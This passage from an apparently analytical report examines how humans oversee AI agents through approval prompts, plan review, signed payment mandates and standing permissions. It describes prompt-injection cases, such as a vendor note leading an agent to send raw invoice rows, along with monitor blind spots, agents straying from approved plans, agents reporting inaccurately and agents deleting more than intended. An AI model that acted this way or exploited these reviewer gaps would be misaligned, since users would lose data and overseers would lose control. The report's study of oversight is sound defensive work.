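The difference arises because the reviewer catches a larger share of dangerous actions when there are fewer requests. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the formula gives an average catch rate of just under half over all 125 requests and nearly two-thirds over 80 requests (64% of the total). That gain more than makes up for the dangerous actions that the guard lets through by itself.

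Turan acknowledges that this proves little, because he assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and the middle optimum follows directly from that assumption. He also chose many of the 125 actions because they were hard to judge, and he labeled them all himself. To find out how much reviewers disagree about risk, he had a language model play three reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer classified 87 of the actions as safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

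The simulation also differs from ordinary use in ways that affect the result. About two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, so the guard can't keep many requests from the reviewer without letting dangerous actions through. If only 1% were dangerous, the best escalation rate might be far below 64%. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants recovered after a break.

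Turan's most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. He acknowledges that real people make mistakes from the start and that his figures for how much danger gets through are therefore too low. Judging by the experiment with planted commands, they may be much too low. A reviewer who never tired but caught only 17% of dangerous requests would let through at least 83% of the danger at any escalation rate. Finding out why fresh reviewers miss so much would then improve safety much more than choosing the right rate.

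### Whether fewer requests would restore attention

Defenders of human approval can reply that these findings are evidence against bad prompts, not against approval itself. People stop reading because they get too many requests, nearly all of them trivial. If an agent asked only about a few actions that mattered, people might pay attention again.

Research on vigilance gives this reply some support. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect more signals when events come more slowly, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. They also do better when signals are more frequent. A filter that removed harmless requests would cause both changes. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, and they cite a study that found no significant effect of rarity on such readers. The later findings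 on radiologists make that less reassuring. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

The benefit of filtering depends on how many of the harmful actions the filter forwards. Suppose that ten of the example fleet's 1,000 actions an hour are harmful. A person who reviews all of them and misses 30% of the harmful ones, as in the 2005 search experiment at the same rarity, stops seven. If a filter instead forwards 100 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, 9% of what the reviewer sees is harmful. At the 19% miss rate that Fleck and Mitroff found for targets at 10%, the reviewer stops about 7.3 harmful actions. If only eight of the 100 are harmful, the reviewer stops about 6.5. On these figures, filtering cuts the reviewer's work by nine-tenths but hardly changes the number of harmful actions stopped.

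If reviewers caught harmful actions at the rates measured with the planted commands, sending them fewer requests would help more in relative terms but still leave most of the harm. A reviewer deep into a session who sees all ten harmful actions in an hour stops about 0.5 of them on average. A fresh reviewer who sees nine of them stops about 1.5, three times as many, but 8.5 of the ten still go through.

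Reviewers who receive fewer requests may therefore need practice at recognising harmful ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals detect more of them even after signals become rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that mixing in known targets, with feedback after each answer, reduced misses. The gain depended on how often the same kind of target had appeared in the practice trials, so practice with planted deletions might do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password.

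A direct test would compare developers who see many prompts over several weeks with developers who see only a few important ones, with planted commands in both groups. Anthropic compared early and late prompts within a session, which cannot show whether people would lose the habit of clicking yes if they rarely saw a prompt. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if developers read these requests far more carefully than the testers read theirs.

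## What an approval request must show

A reviewer can read a whole request and still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the facts that make the action harmful. Defenders of case-by-case approval can therefore argue that the problem lies in the content of requests as well as their number, and that better requests would fix it. Researchers have tested several kinds of improved request.

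### When every step is allowed

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Then it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

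Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is a plausible name for a file of totals. The user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier to see the problem, and the prompt doesn't show that.

This is a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the action itself. Reading each prompt more carefully helps with local violations but not with cumulative ones, because the prompt for each step contains nothing to object to. Cumulative violations can also happen without an attacker. For example, an agent might include the raw rows because an auditor would probably find them useful.

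### Four versions of the same request

The researchers behind the invoice example ran an experiment to find out how much seeing the missing history helps approvers. The decision times in the staffing estimates come from this experiment. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, made 960 approval decisions in scenarios about email, shared documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe.

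The volunteers were split evenly between four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but put the instruction first and combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether sending it would break the instruction.

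| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better requests more than halved the share of unsafe actions that reviewers approved, and roughly doubled the time reviewers took. Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but this is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked version than with the log, but only 20 people used each interface, and the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

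The linked version also made no difference in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The researchers suggest that one statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Unsafe requests were more common in this study than in any ordinary workplace. People miss more when targets are rare, so the catch rates would probably be lower in practice. Wrong refusals would also matter more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers kept their error rates from the study. With the linked version, they would stop 7.6 unsafe actions, compared with 4.5 with the short description. But they would also refuse 140 harmless requests instead of 83, and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. Stopping each additional unsafe action would therefore take about an hour and a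 half more review and lead to 19 more wrong refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the action would have done.

The statements the volunteers saw were also correct, but in real use a program has to work out the consequences. The researchers built a monitor to do this, which tracks the files and messages that each new file draws on. In a separate test, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations (86%), but only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing.

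Those misses could cancel out the benefit of linking. Volunteers with the linked version refused 73% of the cumulative violations they saw, compared with 64% for those with the log. If the monitor found 86% of violations and reviewers caught none of the rest, reviewers would stop about 63% overall, no more than with the log. This is a worst case, because reviewers could still read the history themselves. But people who trust the statement may not read it, and the researchers want to test this with deliberately wrong statements.

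### What prompts left out in practice

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with six involving both.

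A clearer prompt could therefore have directly helped in only about a tenth of the reports. Better prompts might also have persuaded some users who had turned prompts off to keep them on. But the reports can't show how often approval fails, because a user who refuses a harmful command has little reason to post about it.

A harmless action can be hard to recognise when the approval prompt shows only a command. In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needed to change one word in a file and asked the user to approve a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The user had to decipher the script, but could have judged the change at a glance if the prompt had shown it directly.

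Nobody can reliably list the effects of a command like "python3 setup.py" before it runs. For this reason, researchers built a file system that lets the agent run the command and holds the changes in a staging area. The user later reviews the actual changes in one batch and decides whether to keep them. The system requests approval beforehand only for access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

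In a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task and stayed in the staging area for the user to find. Staging shows the reviewer actual changes rather than predicted ones, but it covers only files. A payment or an email to a customer takes effect outside the file system, so the user still has to judge it in advance.

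### Evidence that reassures

More evidence can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from the agent, half of which were wrong.

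The standard interface listed the agent's actions alongside screenshots. A new interface added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Every item linked to its evidence.

Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new interface and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the standard one. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain came from two correct answers that they rejected only with the standard one.

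Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the standard one. The experiment was small, and the interval around this difference reaches almost to zero, but there is a plausible explanation. The requirement marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick next to it.

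The same thing happened with an ordinary log in the team's first study. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. An approval request that repeats the agent's account of its work can pass on the agent's mistakes. The monitor in the four-interface study avoids this by recording what the agent's tools actually do.

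Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

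The participants did review the work, making at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known that something was wrong.

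The 43 failures break down as follows.

| How the review failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43), the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review is better.

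A visible error seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. The share of defects fixed also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Participants in both experiments judged finished work, whereas an approval request comes before the action. They also had more material and more time than a typical prompt allows, and still missed many of the errors. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should point out which requirements nobody has checked, but they did not test this. For the billing code, "no test includes a refund" would show the reviewer where to look, while "all tests passed", though also true, would encourage her to approve the defect.

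### Reviewing the plan

Developers can have the agent ask for approval of its whole plan before it starts, instead of improving the request for each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests for single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely.

That may be true, but a plan also gives the user more to disagree with. If each step had a 3% chance of putting the user off, independently of the others, a plan with n steps would be rejected with probability

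1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 steps this comes to 39%. So the whole difference could arise even if users thought no more about each step in a plan than about a single request. Anthropic doesn't say how many plans it counted, how long they were, or what it counted as a rejection. A user who wants one detail changed may have to reject the whole plan. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with. The figure shows that users often disagree with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

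The better argument for plans is that they show how the agent has interpreted its instruction. If the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" had seen a plan that began "delete matching branches on the shared server", she could have corrected it in a sentence before the agent did any work. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, so it can expose a cumulative violation that the agent has planned from the start. If the plan for the invoices included "attach the raw rows for reference", the user would see the conflict with her instruction.

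For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many of the developers put considerable effort into planning with their agents. They questioned the agent's design choices, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this partly because they found a design easier to change than finished code.

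The developers also found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. One imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write code for exactly that route, when the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. A plan that repeated "stop at T" would fit both versions, so approving it would not establish which one the developer wanted.

### When the agent departs from the plan

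Several of these developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent then did. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most gave their agents small tasks, which makes not watching less risky, but they still relied on the agent to follow the plan.

Agents often don't follow their plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs, across four language models, in which a coding agent tried to fix software faults. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and test the change. The plan was given as advice in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced it.

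The researchers scored how closely each run followed the plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it first reached in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, which gives a compliance score of 0.63. But it has skipped all the testing, which may be the part of the plan that persuaded the user to approve it.

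Compliance with the plan varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the fault, while Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added extra work. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of faults. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs.

These results don't show how often a current agent departs from a plan its user approved, because the plans came from the agent's developers and the models were mostly small or fairly old. Some departures are also sensible, because an agent learns things during the work that nobody knew when the plan was written. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decisions nobody could have predicted during planning.

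In the invoice example, the agent could present a flawless plan before it starts: calculate the totals, save them in report.csv and send the file to the auditor. The user would be right to approve it. But the agent reads the vendor's note only later, and its final action still matches the last line of the plan. The approval is then worse than useless, because it gives the user a reason to trust the file.

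Plan review therefore needs a second check during the work. The software could compare each consequential action with the plan and stop the agent if they differ. It would have to check the contents of report.csv and where they came from, since the file name and recipient match the plan. The execution gate in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* does part of this. It ties each approval to the exact action the user reviewed, so the agent can't swap in another file afterwards, and checks the file's history against the user's original instruction.

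### Asking for a reason

Better requests and plans don't ensure that the reviewer thinks about what they contain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that software should sometimes make her do so before it accepts an approval. At high-stakes moments, it could present a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also have her record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation.

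In the invoice case, an honest answer would be "I'm assuming that report.csv contains only totals." Once the user has written that, the obvious next step is to open the file. Recording an expectation first could also expose a misreading. A user who had written that she expected to delete about 25 emails would be startled by a request to delete 675.

The proposal addresses the most common failure in the programming experiment, which was that people made general checks without asking what specifically could be wrong. It would help people less if they tested the wrong risk or misread the evidence. People could also learn to type "looks fine" as automatically as they now click yes. Mitchell and colleagues base their case on earlier research on automation and decision-making, and report no trial of the idea with agents.

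They partly accept that better tools would improve oversight, but don't think tools are enough. Explanations only help people who engage with them, and in their view long use of AI weakens the skills needed to do so. No interface can fully make up for a session that has gone on too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. So they also want employers to provide breaks, training and regular practice without AI.

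All of this takes time. The Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy calls the proposal very inconvenient and lists pauses and delays among its drawbacks. If writing a reason took 30 seconds, reviewers would need more than eight extra hours for every hour the example fleet runs. Asking for a reason for only one action in 100 would reduce this to five minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

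Asking for reasons is therefore practical only if the software can pick out the few actions that deserve them. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are, and the user's consent to everything else depends on that decision.

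## Standing delegations

A developer whose agent runs the same test script 40 times a day can click "don't ask again" the first time. This creates a standing delegation that covers all later runs. A power of attorney similarly lets a relative pay someone's bills without asking each time.

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets the moment they go on sale, while she is asleep. A complete grant would name her as the person giving it and identify the agent that may use it. It would state the purpose (two people going to this concert) and the acts it covers (one purchase of two tickets for at most $1,000). It would also include an end date, a way to cancel it, and a rule on whether the agent may pass the job to another agent. Many grants leave most of this out. For example, "Don't ask again" roughly defines which acts the agent may perform, but doesn't include a purpose or an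 end date.

### Delegation between people

The law of agency has long dealt with the same questions for people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of US case law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two people. One agrees to have the other act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Lawyers call the second person an agent, but this report uses "representative" to avoid confusion with the software.

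A representative has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a law-school text, divides actual authority into express authority, for what the principal directly ordered, and implied authority, for whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A driver told to deliver a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense, but not a games console. By the same test, a coding agent told to fix a failing test may run the test, but upgrading a library for every project on the machine probably goes too far.

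The representative must also interpret his instructions as he knows the principal means them or, if he doesn't know, as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context. This would settle the case of the user whose agent deleted 675 emails when she meant only 25. A human assistant who knew what she meant would have had no authority to delete the rest, even if the grammar of her instruction favored deleting them. An assistant who didn't know should probably have asked, since he could see how many messages he would be deleting.

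In another Open Casebook example, a photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques. The manager understands that she may not make other agreements for the photographer. A magazine sends a cheque with a line printed on the back saying that endorsing it gives up all claims against the magazine. The manager clearly has authority to deposit cheques, but giving up the claims seems to fall outside her authority under the Restatement's test. A command that an AI agent is permitted to run can also have extra effects of this kind.

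Outsiders can't see what a principal has privately told her representative, so the law also recognises apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that this exists when a third party reasonably believes the representative has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm tells a supplier that an assistant places its orders, but privately tells the assistant to stay under $500. If the assistant orders $2,000 worth of goods, the supplier can probably hold the firm to the order.

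A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means accepting it afterwards and becoming responsible for it as if she had authorised it. A developer who reviews an agent's unrequested changes and keeps them does something similar. Ratification can settle who is responsible for an act, but refusing to ratify the deletion of a team's branches doesn't restore the branches.

People often put larger grants of authority in writing as a power of attorney, which the representative can show to a bank or a land registry. A limited power covers specified acts, such as the sale of one house, while a general power covers most of the principal's affairs. The authority usually ends when the principal loses the capacity to act for herself, but the document can make it continue, or even begin, at that point. A general power that applies after the principal loses capacity needs an especially trustworthy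 representative, because she can no longer supervise him.

### Software owes no duties

The law can tolerate broad grants of authority because it places duties on the representative. Under the Restatement, he must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions. If he doesn't, she can sue him. The prospect of a lawsuit or dismissal gives him a reason to ask her when he is unsure.

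An AI agent has no legal duties and no money to pay damages. Developers can train a model to ask before it does something doubtful, but if it fails to ask, the principal has no claim against it and has to look for a person or company to hold responsible. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a system for purchases by agents, lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among the candidates. The system supplies evidence for such disputes but leaves liability rules to the payment networks.

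A company's promise can fill part of the gap. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. Claims may fail if those instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. A human representative would still have a duty to interpret "best" sensibly, but this protection may not apply when the customer relied most on the agent's judgement.

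The analogy therefore fits the grant of authority better than it fits the agent. The legal questions about scope, expiry and revocation still apply, as does the standard of what a reasonable person would have understood the grant to allow. But an AI agent has no duty to stay within the limits, so other software has to enforce them.

### A signed grant, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how software can do this. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 added purchases made in the user's absence. Google has handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2 is still in pre-release, so what follows describes its design, not how well it works.

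AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that attackers cannot feasibly be stopped from planting instructions that an agent will follow. It requires the user to consent on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. The user's approval there produces signed documents called mandates.

When the user is present, approval is still case by case, but with better records. The agent puts together a cart, the merchant signs it, and the trusted surface shows her the finished cart and the payment. When she approves both, this creates a checkout mandate, which records for the merchant what she agreed to buy, and a payment mandate, which records for the payment companies what she agreed to pay. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, which is a short code that would change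 if anyone altered the cart.

If she will be absent when the purchase is made, there is no cart for her to sign yet. The agent must repeat back what it understands she wants, and she confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check. She then approves "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished cart, along with the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for the task.

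One sample mandate in AP2's documentation allows an agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200. The mandate expires an hour after it is issued. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that cart, then presents them with the open mandates.

The merchant can then check several things:

- that the signatures form an unbroken chain from the user's approval to this purchase
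- that the cart is the one the merchant signed
- that the cart meets every condition in the checkout mandate

The payment companies similarly check the amount and the payee. A cart with two pairs would fail, as would a price of $210. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a condition that the merchant's software doesn't recognise also counts as failed, and the merchant may then ask for the user's direct approval. For a single purchase, the agent may try the mandate again only if the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous attempt.

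The merchant cannot check whether the user still wants the sneakers or whether the agent searched sensibly. In one version of the system, the company that provides the agent also runs the trusted surface and signs the mandate for the user, so the merchant must also trust that the company obtained her consent.

The conditions also have to be precise enough for a program to test. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. AP2's standard conditions can easily express the price limit but not "close", so the agent has to turn that word into a list of acceptable tickets. If the list includes seats in the back row, the merchant will accept a purchase of those seats as fully authorised. The user's best chance to object is when the agent repeats its understanding to her. The merchant can also bring her back into the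 process if her request is too vague to fulfil with confidence.

Other payment companies are developing similar systems. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent also records what the user authorised, and it gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. Verifiable Intent authorisations last about 15 minutes for immediate purchases and 24 hours to 30 days for autonomous ones, according to the website Legal Context Protocol. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework. American Express published its own framework in October 2026, but had no live integrations at the time.

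### The grants people actually write

Users of coding agents rarely specify this much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without an approval prompt. The company says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as "Bash(python:*)", which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

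That rule is broad because Python is a general programming language. The developer may have been thinking of the scripts in her project, but the agent can write a new program and run it under the same rule. That program could delete her files or send her passwords to a stranger.

Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of users who had written an allow-rule. About 97% of rule-writers had given their agent almost unlimited permission if the figures are shares of all users, and just under half had if they are shares of rule-writers. Such broad permissions are common in either case, and the share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

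The figures don't show how often a broad rule led to harm. Some users may have been working on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them, where a broad rule is reasonable. The company also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A user who clicks "don't ask again" is trying to get rid of a prompt. The experiment with planted commands suggests that she may be making her most far-reaching decision without reading carefully.

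Claude Code's auto mode now ignores users' permission rules that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so that a second model can check those commands. Anthropic is in effect overruling a permission the user gave explicitly. This is easier to justify than giving an agent more authority than the user granted, because an agent with less can still ask for more.

### When a grant outlives its purpose

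A grant with the right scope can become outdated within a month. For example, the user who asked for sneakers may buy a pair herself on day 3 of a 30-day authorisation. If the online price falls on day 20, the agent can still buy a second pair with every signature valid.

A human assistant who knew about the first pair would have lost his authority to buy another. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the representative should realise the principal would no longer agree. A digital permission has no such rule unless somebody builds one in. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks, describes how a stored credential can keep giving access long after the user meant it to lapse. It found that researchers have studied how agents accumulate and retrieve information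 more than how to govern or revoke it. The survey does not measure how often old permissions cause harm.

Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules but leaves them in the user's settings file, so they apply again as soon as she switches to another mode. Suppose a developer added the allow-rule "Bash(python:*)" in March for a data-cleaning job and has used auto mode since August. In October she switches to manual approval for some delicate work, expecting to see every command, but the forgotten rule lets any Python program run without a prompt.

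Revoking a grant can also be harder than making it. In agency law, the principal can revoke a representative's actual authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when he has notice of it. His apparent authority lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe in it, so a principal who dismisses her buyer should also tell her suppliers. A signed mandate raises the same problem, because the merchant relies on the signature, not on the user's later instructions to her agent. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates. But it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the user would need a way to cancel a mandate through software that the model can't influence.

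Short expiry dates reduce the risk but bring back some of the work of case-by-case approval. Suppose each of the 50 agents in the example fleet needs four grants, and a person takes 33.2 seconds to renew each grant, the median time for a decision with linked evidence. If the need for a grant ends at a random moment, the grant stays valid for another half of its lifetime on average, and the agent keeps working at 20 actions an hour.

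| Lifetime of a grant | Renewals a day | Review time a day | Average actions an agent takes before an unneeded grant expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,600 | 14.8 hours | 10 |
| One working day | 200 | 1.8 hours | 80 |
| One working week | 40 | 22 minutes | 400 |

Approving all 8,000 actions a day would take about 74 hours, so even hourly renewal saves most of that time. The review times are probably too low, though, because a grant that covers hundreds of actions deserves more thought than a single action. Someone who renews 200 similar grants every day may also soon stop reading them.

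### When one agent instructs another

An agent with a large task often divides it among sub-agents. The main agent writes the sub-agents' instructions, which may arrive in the same form as instructions from a user. A sub-agent then has no reliable way to tell which parts came from the principal and which the main agent added.

In the invoice example, an instruction planted in a vendor's note led the agent to put raw rows in a file that should have held only totals. Suppose the agent had given the last step to a sub-agent with the message "send report.csv, including the raw rows, to the auditor". The sub-agent would have seen neither the user's instruction nor the vendor's note. As far as it could tell, the principal would want the raw rows sent, and a check comparing its action with its instructions would find no conflict.

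Under the Restatement, a representative may appoint a subagent only if he has the authority, and he is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The principal can therefore hold someone accountable even if she never meets the subagent. When the representative and the subagent are both software, the representative can't bear that responsibility.

Engineers have proposed chains of signed delegations in which each agent can pass on only part of the authority it holds. A main agent that may spend $200 could give a sub-agent permission to spend $50, but not $500. These chains wouldn't help with the invoices, because the main agent had permission to send files to the auditor and passed on nothing more. The sub-agent would also need the user's original words, in a form that the main agent could not alter.

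AP2 avoids part of the problem by tying each open mandate to one agent's key, so a sub-agent can't complete the purchase with its own key. The main agent can still have other agents search for products and may rely on what they report. AP2's specification says one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the current version doesn't cover this.

### Consent to acts nobody foresaw

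If consent is agreement to an act under a particular description, people may not be able to consent to acts that nobody has yet described. Medical researchers have argued for years about this problem in biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for future research. When a donor gives a sample, nobody knows which studies will use it.

Under broad consent, a biobank donor agrees once to a wide range of future research, usually on condition that an ethics committee approves each study. Critics object that she can't give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. Defenders reply that she consents to a way of making decisions rather than to each study, and that she can understand what kind of research the biobank supports, who decides on each study and how she can withdraw.

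Under dynamic consent, researchers tell the donor about new projects through an online account, where she can agree, refuse or change her general preferences. This gives her more information and control, but it takes up her time. Some donors stop answering, and those who continue may not be typical of the people the researchers want to study. A biobank that asks about every project can tire its donors, just as a coding agent that asks about every command can tire its users.

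A standing delegation resembles the broad consent that biobank donors give, but it often lacks the review process that makes broad consent defensible. Donors agree to a process in which the biobank has months to consider an unexpected study, and people who aren't running the study can refuse permission. A developer who allows "Bash(python:*)" only agrees to let the agent run Python commands without asking, and the agent may then do something unexpected within seconds, with nobody else involved.

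Under agency law, a principal can consent in advance to conduct that would otherwise breach her representative's duty of loyalty. The consent must concern either a specific act or acts "of a specified type" that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, and the representative must disclose the material facts. If the same rule applied to AI agents, advance consent would cover unforeseen acts of a kind the principal had in mind, but not unforeseen kinds of act.

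The user who wanted concert tickets may never have thought about row F, but buying seats there is the kind of thing she asked for. Signing her up for the venue's paid membership to get early access is not, even if it costs less than her limit. An AP2 mandate that listed only the tickets would block a cart containing the membership, because the cart may contain only listed items. The developer's rule for Python doesn't limit the kind of act in this way, because it specifies only the tool, and an agent can use Python for almost any kind of act.

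This favours a mixture of the two biobank models, in which the grant covers a recognisable kind of act and the agent asks again before doing a different kind. The difficulty is recognising a new kind of act before it happens. The merchant's software can do this for items in a cart, but it is much harder to do for a shell command.

### What is left of approval

Of the three purposes of approval, a standing delegation best serves authorisation. A user who signs a mandate for one pair of sneakers at up to $200 has authorised a purchase at $199 about as clearly as if she had approved it in person. Her authorisation may even be clearer, because she made one decision with some care instead of answering the last of 50 prompts. But a developer who sets a rule permitting any Python program has not authorised most of what the rule lets the agent do.

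A delegation catches only errors that break its limits, so the developer's Python rule catches almost none. In the sneaker purchase, the merchant will reject the wrong size and the payment companies will reject a price of $210, and their software checks the hundredth purchase as thoroughly as the first. But the purchase will still go through if the user gave the wrong size herself, or if a shop she didn't list sells the sneakers for less.

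The principal can object to the agent's reading of her instructions only when she makes the grant, and only if the agent shows her that reading. AP2 requires the agent to show it, so a user who meant the front rows can object to a list that includes the back rows. With "Don't ask again", she sees one command but not how the agent will interpret later tasks in which it relies on her answer. If the agent later takes "clean up old branches" to include the team's shared branches, it won't prompt her, so she won't have a chance to correct it.

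## Consent to rules instead of single acts

A developer who clicks "don't ask again" decides in advance about one kind of command. Policy-level consent extends this to everything the agent might do. The principal approves a set of rules that determine which actions go ahead, which the software refuses and which need a person's approval.

Consent to rules works in three stages. The principal states the rules, usually in ordinary words. A person or a program translates them into conditions that software can test. A mechanism outside the agent then tests every action before the agent can carry it out. Any stage can go wrong, and mistakes in the translation are the easiest to overlook.

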